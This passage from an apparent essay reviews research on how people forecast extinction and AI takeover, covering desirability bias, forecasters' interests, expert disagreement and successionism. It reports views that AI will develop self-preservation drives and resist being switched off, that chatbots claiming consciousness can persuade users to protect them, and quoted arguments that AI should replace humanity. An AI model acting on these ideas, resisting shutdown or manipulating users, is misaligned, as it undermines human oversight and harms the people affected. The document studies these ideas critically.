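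Extinction ranks higher when the question is worded differently. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction was more important to fund than areas such as education and health care. The average answer was 5.4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant equally important. People may find a single category labelled "other areas of government" less pressing than healthcare and poverty listed by name.

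### Asking about a city first

In a preregistered experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues tried to make the size of the loss more obvious. Half of the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to deserve top priority. Then all participants answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth. The median answer to this second question was 9.5% among those who had considered the city first and 20% among the other half.

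Participants then rated whether limited resources should go to extinction risks or to each of five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise extinction). The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the city group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers concluded that people do not set priorities mainly by comparing how likely extinction is with how likely it would need to be to be a priority.

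This result is weaker than it looks, because the city question changed few people's verdicts. The share whose required probability exceeded their own estimate fell only from 75% to 63%. If that 12% of the group had each rated extinction one point higher, the average would have risen by 0.12, close to the actual rise of 0.10. With about 500 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.26 or more. It would probably have detected a shift among these people from neutral to strongly favouring extinction, but not a shift of one point.

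### Training in expected value

The other experiment used a 10–15 minute course in expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. For example, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so it is better than saving one life for certain. In one exercise, a volcanic eruption was unlikely but could kill thousands of people, which was a large enough possible loss to justify paying for precautions. 85% of the people who took the course answered at least two of three practice problems correctly. The researchers told them to apply what they had learned to the remaining questions.

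The course did not change priorities. The average was −0.69 with training and −0.68 without it, and the required probability was nearly the same (20% against 22%). But the median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was only 5% among trained participants, compared with 12% in the control group. As a result, the share who required a higher probability than they had estimated was larger with training (77% against 61%), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

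Practice with probabilities may have made people's estimates more careful, or the unlikely volcano may have prompted them to write smaller numbers. Untrained people may also give a high probability partly to show that they think extinction matters, and no longer need to once they learn that an unlikely event can matter a great deal. The experiment does not show which median is closer to the truth, but a short course more than halved the median estimate without mentioning any new evidence about asteroids or AI.

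Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but the difference between their own control groups is a reason to doubt this. The control group averaged 0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the training experiment, although the researchers recruited Americans for both through the same online platform, two months apart. Participants in the city experiment had just read about a risk that would kill everyone on Earth, which may have led them to give extinction a higher priority.

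### Extinction compared with near-extinction

Schubert and colleagues adapted a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to find out how bad people think extinction would be. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those participants whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. They counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Parfit thought the second difference was greater but expected most people to disagree.

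He was right about most people. The researchers also gave other groups altered versions of the task. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad in samples of 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Control: the catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
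| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors recover, and the future is long and far better than today | 77% | 67% |

All of these differences from the control version were statistically significant except the American result for sterility (p = 0.059). The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term future. When they gave the control version to people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad.

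Some of the changes could have other causes. People may care more about preserving the species when judging zebras and more about individuals when judging humans. Participants who were reminded of the long-term consequences were also told that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed most people. A participant in the control group who expected civilisation to collapse for good if 80% of people died had less reason to see a large difference between 80% and 100% dying.

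The version with an excellent future gives participants new facts, so the higher figure doesn't show that the other participants made an error. In a separate study, people expected the future to be about as good as the present, and the better they expected it to be, the worse they tended to judge extinction (r = 0.51). Someone who expects little from the future can consistently believe that killing 80% of people would do most of the harm that extinction would.

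### Scope neglect and other explanations

Scope neglect is a failure to care more when more is at stake. For example, someone might offer as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Scope neglect affects how people value an outcome, not how likely they think it is.

The answers to Parfit's question are poor evidence of scope neglect. In a world of eight billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and killing everyone adds 1.6 billion. People who count the deaths will therefore say that the first difference is greater. They are neglecting something only if, when future generations came to mind, they would count them too. The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that some people had overlooked the future. But at least half of those who received it still disagreed with Parfit.

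The city experiment is better evidence. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as a city of one million. Suppose someone would give top priority to saving the city only if its destruction were certain. If they valued every life equally and thought the two risks equally easy to reduce, they should give the same priority to a 0.0125% risk of extinction. Even after thinking about the city, the median participant required a 9.5% risk of extinction before giving it top priority, 760 times as much. The required probability also depended on whether participants answered another question first, which should not affect someone who had already taken the number of lives into account.

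Different values could explain part of the gap between risk and priority. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people may think relieving present suffering matters more than protecting humanity's future. About a quarter of their American participants said extinction within 100 years would be neither good nor bad. But indifference to future generations cannot explain a threshold of 9.5%, because the eight billion people who would die are alive now.

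Doubt about whether effort would help is harder to dismiss. In one study, 92% of participants said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, and in another, 67% agreed that society could reduce it meaningfully this century. But neither question covered how much a given effort would achieve. Suppose someone puts the risk at 5% and thinks a huge programme would lower it to 4.99%. With eight billion people alive, the programme would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If spending the same money on healthcare would save two million, someone who counts only people now alive should put healthcare first.

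If people's percentages only roughly express their feelings, the gap may be even smaller. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and says it would have to be 30% to become the top priority may just mean that extinction is unlikely and would have to be fairly likely to come first. The ratio between the two numbers would then mean very little. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, people's estimates of the risk were only weakly related to how much priority they wanted the government to give it (r = 0.18 for the next 100 years, or about 3% of the variance). This could be because beliefs about the risk hardly affect people's priorities, or because percentages measure those beliefs badly.

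Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people to choose between a programme that certainly saves 80 million lives and one that lowers the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, which saves the same number in expectation. Because the researchers supply the numbers, doubt about effectiveness and confusion about one's own estimate would no longer matter. Some people would still prefer the certain benefit because they dislike gambling with lives. Repeating the choice for a single city, with the certain benefit scaled down to match, would show whether the number of people at stake affects the choice.

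### Polls on AI and human extinction

Representative polls usually ask people whether they are concerned, not what probability they assign. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released in September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

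YouGov has asked more specifically how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. The question does not separate how likely people think this is from how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.5% might be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 20% might not be concerned at all because they think humanity has existed long enough.

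Concern has since risen among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups have seen the same advances in AI, so political loyalty may be shaping their answers. They may also follow different news or trust different experts.

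When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were concerned, compared with 46% who had been concerned about AI in 2023, although AI is a technology. The samples and dates differ, but support theory predicts this pattern, since naming a particular danger makes it easier to think of. More people see nuclear war than AI as a likely cause of extinction. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adults could choose up to three dangers from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction", and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

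### Biased forecasts and forecasts that do not guide action

In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the online magazine The Argument, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (The Argument, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI among their top two issues. So only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

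Voters who say AI will likely cause extinction but don't name it as a top issue may not care about it. Or they may name the issues they think politicians can do something about, or say "likely" without much conviction. But if they mean what they say, persuading more people that AI will probably cause extinction would hardly change how many name it as a top issue.

Giving extinction a low priority is therefore poor evidence of a biased forecast. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% risk of extinction this century, and two people both rank preventing it sixth out of eight issues. Anna estimates the risk at 5%, so her forecast is sound, and any mistake she is making is in how she weighs the risk. Ben estimates it at 0.01% because nothing like extinction has ever happened, and he would rank prevention first if he thought the risk was 5%. Better evidence about the risk could change Ben's priorities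 but not Anna's.

Researchers cannot yet tell whether the public underestimates the risk of extinction or recognizes it and puts other things first. Greenberg's median of 0.00001% points to the first explanation, while the percentages that Coleman and colleagues collected point to the second for much of the public. To settle the question, researchers need to know which numbers express what people believe.

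## Hopes and interests in forecasts of advanced AI

Many people who forecast advanced AI have more at stake than the general public. Some hope it will greatly extend their lives, and many earn their living by building it, trying to make it safe, criticising it or investing in it. These hopes and interests could shift their estimates of when advanced AI will arrive and whether it will displace or kill humanity.

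### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

People tend to expect what they want, which may be a sign of desirability bias. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters predicted that Hoover would. But Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that such figures don't show that wishes change expectations. The two camps may have known different things about the candidates, or some voters may have backed the man they expected to win. The same doubt applies to *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, in which experts gave higher probabilities to the scenarios they found more desirable (r = 0.43).

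Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which researchers changed what people wanted. In most of them, participants knew what share of a deck of cards was marked, and drawing a marked card would either win or lose them something. When researchers asked which card would come up, the odds of predicting a marked card were 2.26 times as high when it would win participants something as when it would lose them something. For example, if 50% of people predicted a marked card when it would cost them money, about 69% would predict it when it would earn them money. When researchers instead asked how likely a marked card was, participants' wishes made no difference on average (g = 0.01). In more realistic settings, such as contests between teams, wishes had a small effect on judgments of likelihood (g = 0.20), but this average comes from only five experiments with very different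 results.

Card games might hide a bias in stated probabilities, because someone who knows that half the cards are marked can answer 50%. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, avoided this problem by showing 269 students a video of a close basketball game. A coin toss assigned each student a team, and the student would get a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left. Of the students asked which team would win, 75.4% named their own, compared with 48.9% of those asked which team was more likely to win. Both questions offered the same two teams as answers and logically should get the same answer.

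Park and colleagues suggest that asking people for a prediction seems to invite a hunch, while asking about likelihood directs them to the evidence. Hunches also matter more when the evidence is balanced. In Windschitl, Miller and colleagues' *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, people's wishes affected their predictions of who would win toy car races more when the two cars looked equally fast.

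Hope should therefore affect answers to "Will AI wipe out humanity?" more than answers to "How likely is it?". It might also affect predicted dates, because someone who predicts human-level AI in 2045 is saying what will happen, not how likely it is, and may have little evidence that favours 2045 over 2055. The experiments may understate the effect. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people let their wishes influence their answers less when they expect someone to check those answers, and few forecasters will be alive to see how a forecast for 2100 turns out. Forecasters who think AI could save their lives also stand to gain more than participants in the experiments did.

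### The Maes–Garreau law

The most precise claim about hope in AI forecasting is that people expect life-saving technology to arrive just in time to save them. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published in The Technium in 2007. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, had noticed that some of her colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she plotted the dates people had publicly predicted for this technology against the years they would turn 70, and the two matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data. The journalist Joel Garreau suspected a similar pattern for other technologies.

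According to Kelly's law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Maes reported a stronger pattern, in which the predicted dates fall near the end of that lifetime. The two versions differ in how the predicted wait should change with age. If everyone expects to live to 80, then on Maes's version a 30-year-old predicts that the technology is about 50 years away and a 70-year-old predicts about ten, so the wait shrinks by a year for each year of age. On Kelly's version, the 30-year-old can give any wait up to 50 years and the 70-year-old any wait up to ten. Older people should still give shorter waits on average, unless nearly everyone expects the technology within a few years.

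A prediction that fits the weak version is poor evidence that hope influenced it, since a 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years may simply have drawn that conclusion from the evidence. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity, the point at which superhuman AI transforms the world. Assuming that everyone would live to 100, he found that half of the predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime.

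Kelly also suggests that people cannot picture the world after their own death because technology changes so fast, and so they expect whatever they can picture to arrive within their lifetimes. This would be a cognitive bias rather than a motivated one, because it does not depend on hope. Researchers could distinguish the two by asking about unwelcome technologies, such as new weapons. If Kelly's explanation is right, people should expect these within their lifetimes too, which hope would not explain.

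### Testing the law

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the strong version with a database of 95 published predictions, going back to the 1950s, of when human-level AI would arrive. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of these. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which is about what chance would produce if the predictions were spread evenly over a 50-year range around that date.

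AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between age and predicted waiting time in a later version of the data. The strong version of the law implies a correlation close to −1, and the weak version implies a smaller negative one.

These results do not rule out what Maes saw. AI Impacts notes that uploading could save a person from death directly, while human-level AI might not, so hope might affect only predictions about uploading. The database also consists of predictions people chose to publish, and some people published several.

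Armstrong and Sotala's separate finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was reached, with "expert authority" as one option. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this column as showing who was an expert. As a result, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. The error does not affect the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which depends on the predictors' ages.

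*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that recorded the number of years since each researcher's first degree, a rough measure of age. It also tested for wishful thinking, as AI Impacts had proposed, by checking whether researchers who expected AI to be good for humanity also expected it sooner. In the fullest analysis, neither years since first degree nor optimism about AI significantly predicted the dates that researchers gave, and only the framing of the question did. This counts against a large effect of hope, though a small one could have gone undetected.

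Forecasters have since come to expect advanced AI so soon that the weak version is almost impossible to test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025, most of them early in their careers. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. Nearly anyone under 60 who gives such a date expects AI within their lifetime, whatever they hope. Hope also seems unlikely to explain many of these early dates, since three quarters of the forecasters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

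### Interests that fit any forecast

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always about 20 years away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. Self-interest could explain this, because a researcher who gives such a date gets credit for working on something important and will have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. But a 60-year-old will retire within a few years and a 30-year-old in more than 30, so if this motive were strong, older researchers would predict earlier dates. The correlation with age suggests that they do not. Forecasters may simply choose 20 years because it is a convenient round number.

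Forecasters' fields seem to be related to the dates they give. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions for Grace's article, 54% of those by researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) suggests that AGI researchers may be predisposed to expect early success, and notes that they were the most eager group to answer an earlier survey. Their careers give them a reason to want AGI soon, but the difference could also arise because people who already expect it soon have more reason to choose the field.

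Such interests differ from desirability bias because they often concern what people believe about AI rather than what AI does. A safety researcher does not want humanity to die out, so desirability bias would lower their estimate of the risk. But their funding may depend on others taking the risk seriously, and this interest would raise the estimate. Developers may want to seem harmless to avoid government intervention. Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts from job losses and misinformation, and a low estimate of extinction risk supports their case. Investors profit when others believe that AI will be powerful and safe.

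Most of these stories are easy to reverse. Suppose Maria and Tom are engineers at the same AI company and own the same number of shares. Maria puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and a critic says she is protecting the value of her shares. Tom puts it at 20%, and the critic says he is advertising how powerful the company's product is. Both accounts are plausible, but the critic would also have had an explanation if Maria had said 20% and Tom 1%.

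Suppose engineers with no financial interest would split evenly between low and high forecasts. If the critic's theory also allows for an even split, neither Maria's answer nor Tom's is evidence for it. A theory that owning shares lowers forecasts is more useful because it could turn out to be wrong. If it implies that 80% of engineers with shares will give low forecasts, Maria's answer multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 1.6 (80% divided by 50%), and Tom's multiplies them by 0.4 (20% divided by 50%).

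### Evidence that could reveal an interest

Researchers could ask people for forecasts before and after they change jobs. Suppose a student puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 10%, then lowers it to 1% a year after joining an AI company. Her new interests might be responsible, but so might what she learned there. Her forecast after leaving would help to separate the two. She would still have the knowledge but no longer have a stake in the company (provided she had sold her shares), so a return to 10% would suggest that her stake had influenced the lower forecast. Researchers would also need to follow people who applied for similar jobs and did not get them, because everyone's forecasts may change as AI advances.

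Another approach is to compare anonymous forecasts with public ones. If a random half of a company's engineers answer anonymously and give higher estimates than those who answer under their names, some of the named engineers are probably reporting lower estimates than they believe. If there is no difference, the engineers may still be biased, because people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief will report it in private too.

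Bets give people a reason to be accurate, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. People can bet on earlier events, such as whether AI will automate a certain kind of work by 2030. Even then, Krizan and Windschitl warn that bets can be misleading, because people may dislike betting against an outcome they want. Conversely, an engineer whose savings are all in AI shares might expect rapid progress but bet against it as insurance.

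Forecasters' revisions provide some weaker evidence. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project moved its median date for the full automation of coding about three to five years later, mainly because it had improved its model. A few months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of its forecasters moved a similar estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of results from new AI systems. The project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and might be expected to defend early dates, but that interest alone would not explain the first change. However, a forecaster can respond to evidence and still start from a biased estimate.

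### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those in the other saw AI as an agent that may become uncontrollable and tended to think that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

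Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. For example, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, or knew only the name. Experts who knew more about it were less likely to think that the risks are overstated (r = −0.23) or that people can always switch AI off (r = −0.30). But familiarity accounts for only about 5% and 9% of the variation in these answers, and people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

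Field also tested more directly whether knowledge changes opinions, by randomly assigning each expert one of four texts to read. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions changed little, and Field found no clear effect of any text. However, a short text conveys little knowledge, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text.

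Differences in worldview fit the data better, but they do not explain much. Field defines the "tool" view partly by the belief that the risks are overstated, so saying that experts dismiss the risks because they hold this view would be circular. A fuller explanation would have to show why some experts see AI as a tool and others as an agent.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises behind each disagreement. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196.

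About 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and 26% concerned forecasts, although only 29% of the premises were about causes and 11% about forecasts. Current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements, and value judgments made up 11% of the root disagreements. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues note that opposing experts in a separate project also disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and that their views barely converged over months of working together.

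This does not rule out motives, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the guests argue as they do. Kunda argues that wishes influence beliefs most when the evidence is weak, and claims about how future AI will behave are much harder to check than claims about what AI can do today. Motivated experts would therefore disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, but so would sincere experts who interpret weak evidence differently. The guests were also speaking in public, which gave them reasons to be persuasive.

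Field's data allow a limited test of whether wishes affect views about AI's arrival. If they do, experts who want AGI built sooner should be less likely to say that it is "too far away to be worth worrying about", but the two answers were not significantly related (r = 0.09). However, experts who wanted AGI soon agreed much more strongly that people can always switch AI off, averaging 3.4 out of 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never want it built. Their wish may have made AI seem safer to them, or they may want it soon because they think it is safe.

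The survey gives little support to the idea that financial interests make industry experts dismiss the risks. On average, industry experts agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 out of 5), but with at most 18 industry respondents, chance could easily produce that gap. They also agreed less than academics that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), though a wish to avoid restrictions would be expected to make them agree more. Safety researchers agreed far less than either group that the risks are overstated (1.57). They know more about the arguments, have a professional interest in the risks, and may have entered the field because they were already worried. The survey questioned each of them only once, so it cannot separate these explanations.

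## Motives for welcoming or resisting successors

Most people do not want AI to replace humanity, so desirability bias should usually make replacement seem less likely to them. But some AI researchers and entrepreneurs would welcome it. They hold versions of successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be good or should be accepted. Critics suspect these successionists of making excuses for their work, while the successionists suspect their critics of prejudice against minds unlike their own. Either motive could also distort forecasts.

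### Will it happen, can anyone stop it, and would it be good?

People who talk about successors often make three claims together:

- **Forecast:** successors will replace humanity.
- **Inevitability:** nobody can prevent it.
- **Value:** it would be good.

A person can, without contradiction, think displacement is 70% likely, believe that a treaty would prevent it, and dread it. Another can oppose displacement without expecting it. For example, *Why I am not a successionist* rejects replacing humans even with morally better AI, but rates the risk of an AI catastrophe as low.

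In practice, people mix predictions about successors with judgments about whether they are desirable. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host addressed a group of AI workers. According to one guest, the host said it was amazing to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. The host presented a bold forecast as good news, so anyone who voiced doubts about it would have spoiled the celebration.

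Opponents of succession can also let what they want influence what they think is possible. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a New York symposium where the former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish, and that such an option exists. He may have good reasons for thinking so, but wanting the option to exist also makes it tempting to believe that it does.

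People who believe displacement by successors is inevitable can overestimate its probability because they ignore what people might do to prevent it. Suppose displacement this century has a 60% chance if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they try hard to prevent it, and that they are equally likely to do either. The right forecast is 40%. Someone who thinks displacement is unstoppable ignores the possibility that governments will try, and forecasts 60%. If enough officials come to agree, governments will not try, and the probability will rise to 60%.

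### The case for successors

The best-known image of successionism is the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children". In a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Moravec says he is less alarmed than many people about these machines because he considers them "ourselves in more potent form". On this view, an AI takeover would resemble children inheriting from their parents.

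Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI through rewards), argues that succession is inevitable. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he gives four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

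The lack of a world government does not prove that nobody can stop succession. Countries agreed without one to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though they had less to gain from cheating than they would with AI. Sutton also gives no date, so his argument has little bearing on whether displacement will happen this century. His conclusion covers "augmented humans" as well as AI, and if people with enhanced brains ran the world, humanity might not have lost control.

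Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also sees succession as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. And he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, accepts the four-part argument but not the optimism. He says that someone who disliked the tsar in 1900s Russia would still have wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed.

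In the interview, Sutton acknowledges that succession could turn out badly, and he wants any change to be voluntary. But in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* (2026), he argues that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" because it is the inevitable next step in the universe's development. That does not follow, since death is also inevitable and few people embrace it. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Sutton has also said that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

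Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium, bases his case for successors on value. He wants people to build a "worthy successor". TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes his definition, which requires more capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity has. The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from ability, which many people would dispute. At the symposium, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame further and have experiences better than any human's, we should let it.

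Supporters of succession attach different conditions to it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some of them, citing Faggella, oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it. Faggella's interview *Martin Rees* is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to Faggella's summary, Rees, a cosmologist, thinks that losing our species would be less tragic than missing the chance to seed a more diverse future. An AI company researcher at the symposium set a weaker condition. He told Vox's reporter that it was fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. Terror management theorists would call this kind of survival symbolic immortality.

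*Alignment and succession*, an essay against successionism, distinguishes two versions of the view. Control successionists think AIs should make the decisions, which is compatible with humans living comfortably. Experiential successionists think a universe where only AIs have experiences could be as good as ours or better. Only the experiential version gives people a reason to be content with human extinction.

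### Kulveit's explanation

Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks successionism is false and dangerous. But in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he mostly sets that judgment aside and asks why successionism might spread. Memetics is the study of how ideas, or memes, spread and change, by analogy with genes.

Ideas spread for many reasons besides being true, including that they relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Kulveit bases this on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its prediction errors. He treats conflict between a person's beliefs as another kind of error the brain tries to reduce.

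He then lists five sources of tension about AI:

- **Wanting to be good:** most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could take control from humans, yet they are working to make it more powerful.
- **Sadness at obsolescence:** people value their influence and achievements, which superior AI would undermine.
- **Dread:** the thought of an existential catastrophe is so unpleasant that people have a reason to play it down or see it in a better light.
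- **Fear of being on the losing side:** people feel pressure to embrace what seems inevitable.
- **Faith in progress:** technology has made life better for centuries, which conflicts with warnings about AI.

People respond to such tensions by recombining ideas they have heard. Most of the new combinations do not spread, but people keep and repeat the ones that relieve the tension. Nobody has to design these ideas or intend to deceive anyone. Kulveit concludes that where the tension is strong enough, some idea that relieves it will spread, and only its exact form is uncertain. The most successful form should let people who work on AI believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good.

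Ideas that could lead people to welcome replacement by AI already exist. Some make humanity seem less worth saving, such as the idea that we are cruel apes who have ruined the planet. Others raise the status of AIs by treating them as conscious beings or as our children, or by comparing a preference for humans to racism. Kulveit also points to claims about destiny, quoting three AI entrepreneurs who write that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. He traces another theme, the celebration of power and conquest, to the Italian Futurists. AI may also help spread these ideas, because chatbots that claim to be conscious can persuade users to protect them.

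An engineer who fears that AI could displace humanity may become a successionist, but can also decide that the risk is low, or that responsible people had better build it first. Kulveit thinks successionism is less common than justifications like these. Engineers who decide that the risk is low have lowered a forecast to feel better, while those who become successionists no longer need a low forecast and might even raise it, since they now welcome displacement. So even if Kulveit is right about the motive, AI engineers' forecasts could on average be too low, too high or about right.

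### Testing the explanation

Kulveit quotes successionists but doesn't measure anything, and no published study appears to have tested his explanation. He says the tension is strongest when advanced AI is near and among people socially close to its developers. If he is right, successionism should be more common among AI engineers than among similar engineers elsewhere, and it should grow as AI advances. Among AI engineers, it should be most common in those who take the risks seriously, because someone who thinks AI is harmless has much less tension to resolve.

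The available observations are too limited to check this. Vox's reporter met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium, but the event was invitation-only and devoted to worthy successors. *Alignment and succession* describes successionists as still few but increasingly influential. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, four speakers argued that AI could carry life from Earth, or humanity's legacy, into space. Five argued that superintelligent AI would help humanity survive other threats, which is a reason to welcome AI but not to accept replacement by it.

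Even if successionism were more common among AI engineers, this could have other causes. People who already think AIs should inherit the world have more reason to build them. Some people may also profess enthusiasm for AI that they do not feel, to protect their social status. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview, reports that "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

*Alignment and succession* offers a cultural explanation. It suggests that many mathematically gifted people come to see abstract order as purer than messy human life, and that successionism also borrows from the expansion of moral concern to women, racial minorities and animals. A survey of AI engineers and pure mathematicians with no part in AI could distinguish this explanation from Kulveit's. If the love of abstraction is the main cause, both groups should find successionism about equally attractive, whereas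 the engineers should find it more attractive if Kulveit is right.

One commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that this kind of explanation would discredit far too many beliefs. Many true beliefs are comforting. A patient who learns that a tumour is benign feels relief, but the relief is no reason to doubt the test. Critics can also tell a similar story about people who believe that AI will cause a catastrophe. The commenter accepted that relief from tension might explain part of successionism's spread, but thought that reasoning about value, consciousness and the long-run future also plays a substantial part for most successionists.

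Kulveit replied that he does not think most ideas spread by relieving tension. The rule that drivers stop at red lights, for example, spreads because it is useful. He argued that the spread of successionism needs another explanation because it does not help people predict what they will observe, control their surroundings or cooperate. He also argued that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. Without philosophical training and discipline, they will tend to choose the position that suits what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he discusses, and he granted that belief in AI catastrophe is also a strange and interesting case.

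This answers the charge that he would discredit every comforting belief. But the reply depends on his view that the arguments for successionism are bad, which is the question his essay sets aside. It gives people who find those arguments convincing no new reason to doubt them, a limit that debunking arguments generally share. Some people also reach similar conclusions by careful argument. Forethought, a research group, defends handing over to AIs that pursue what is objectively good. It argues that the future is likely to fall far short of its potential anyway, and that human values will change greatly with or without AI. It also suggests a compromise in which present-day values govern the nearby region of space and AIs create as much value as possible further away.

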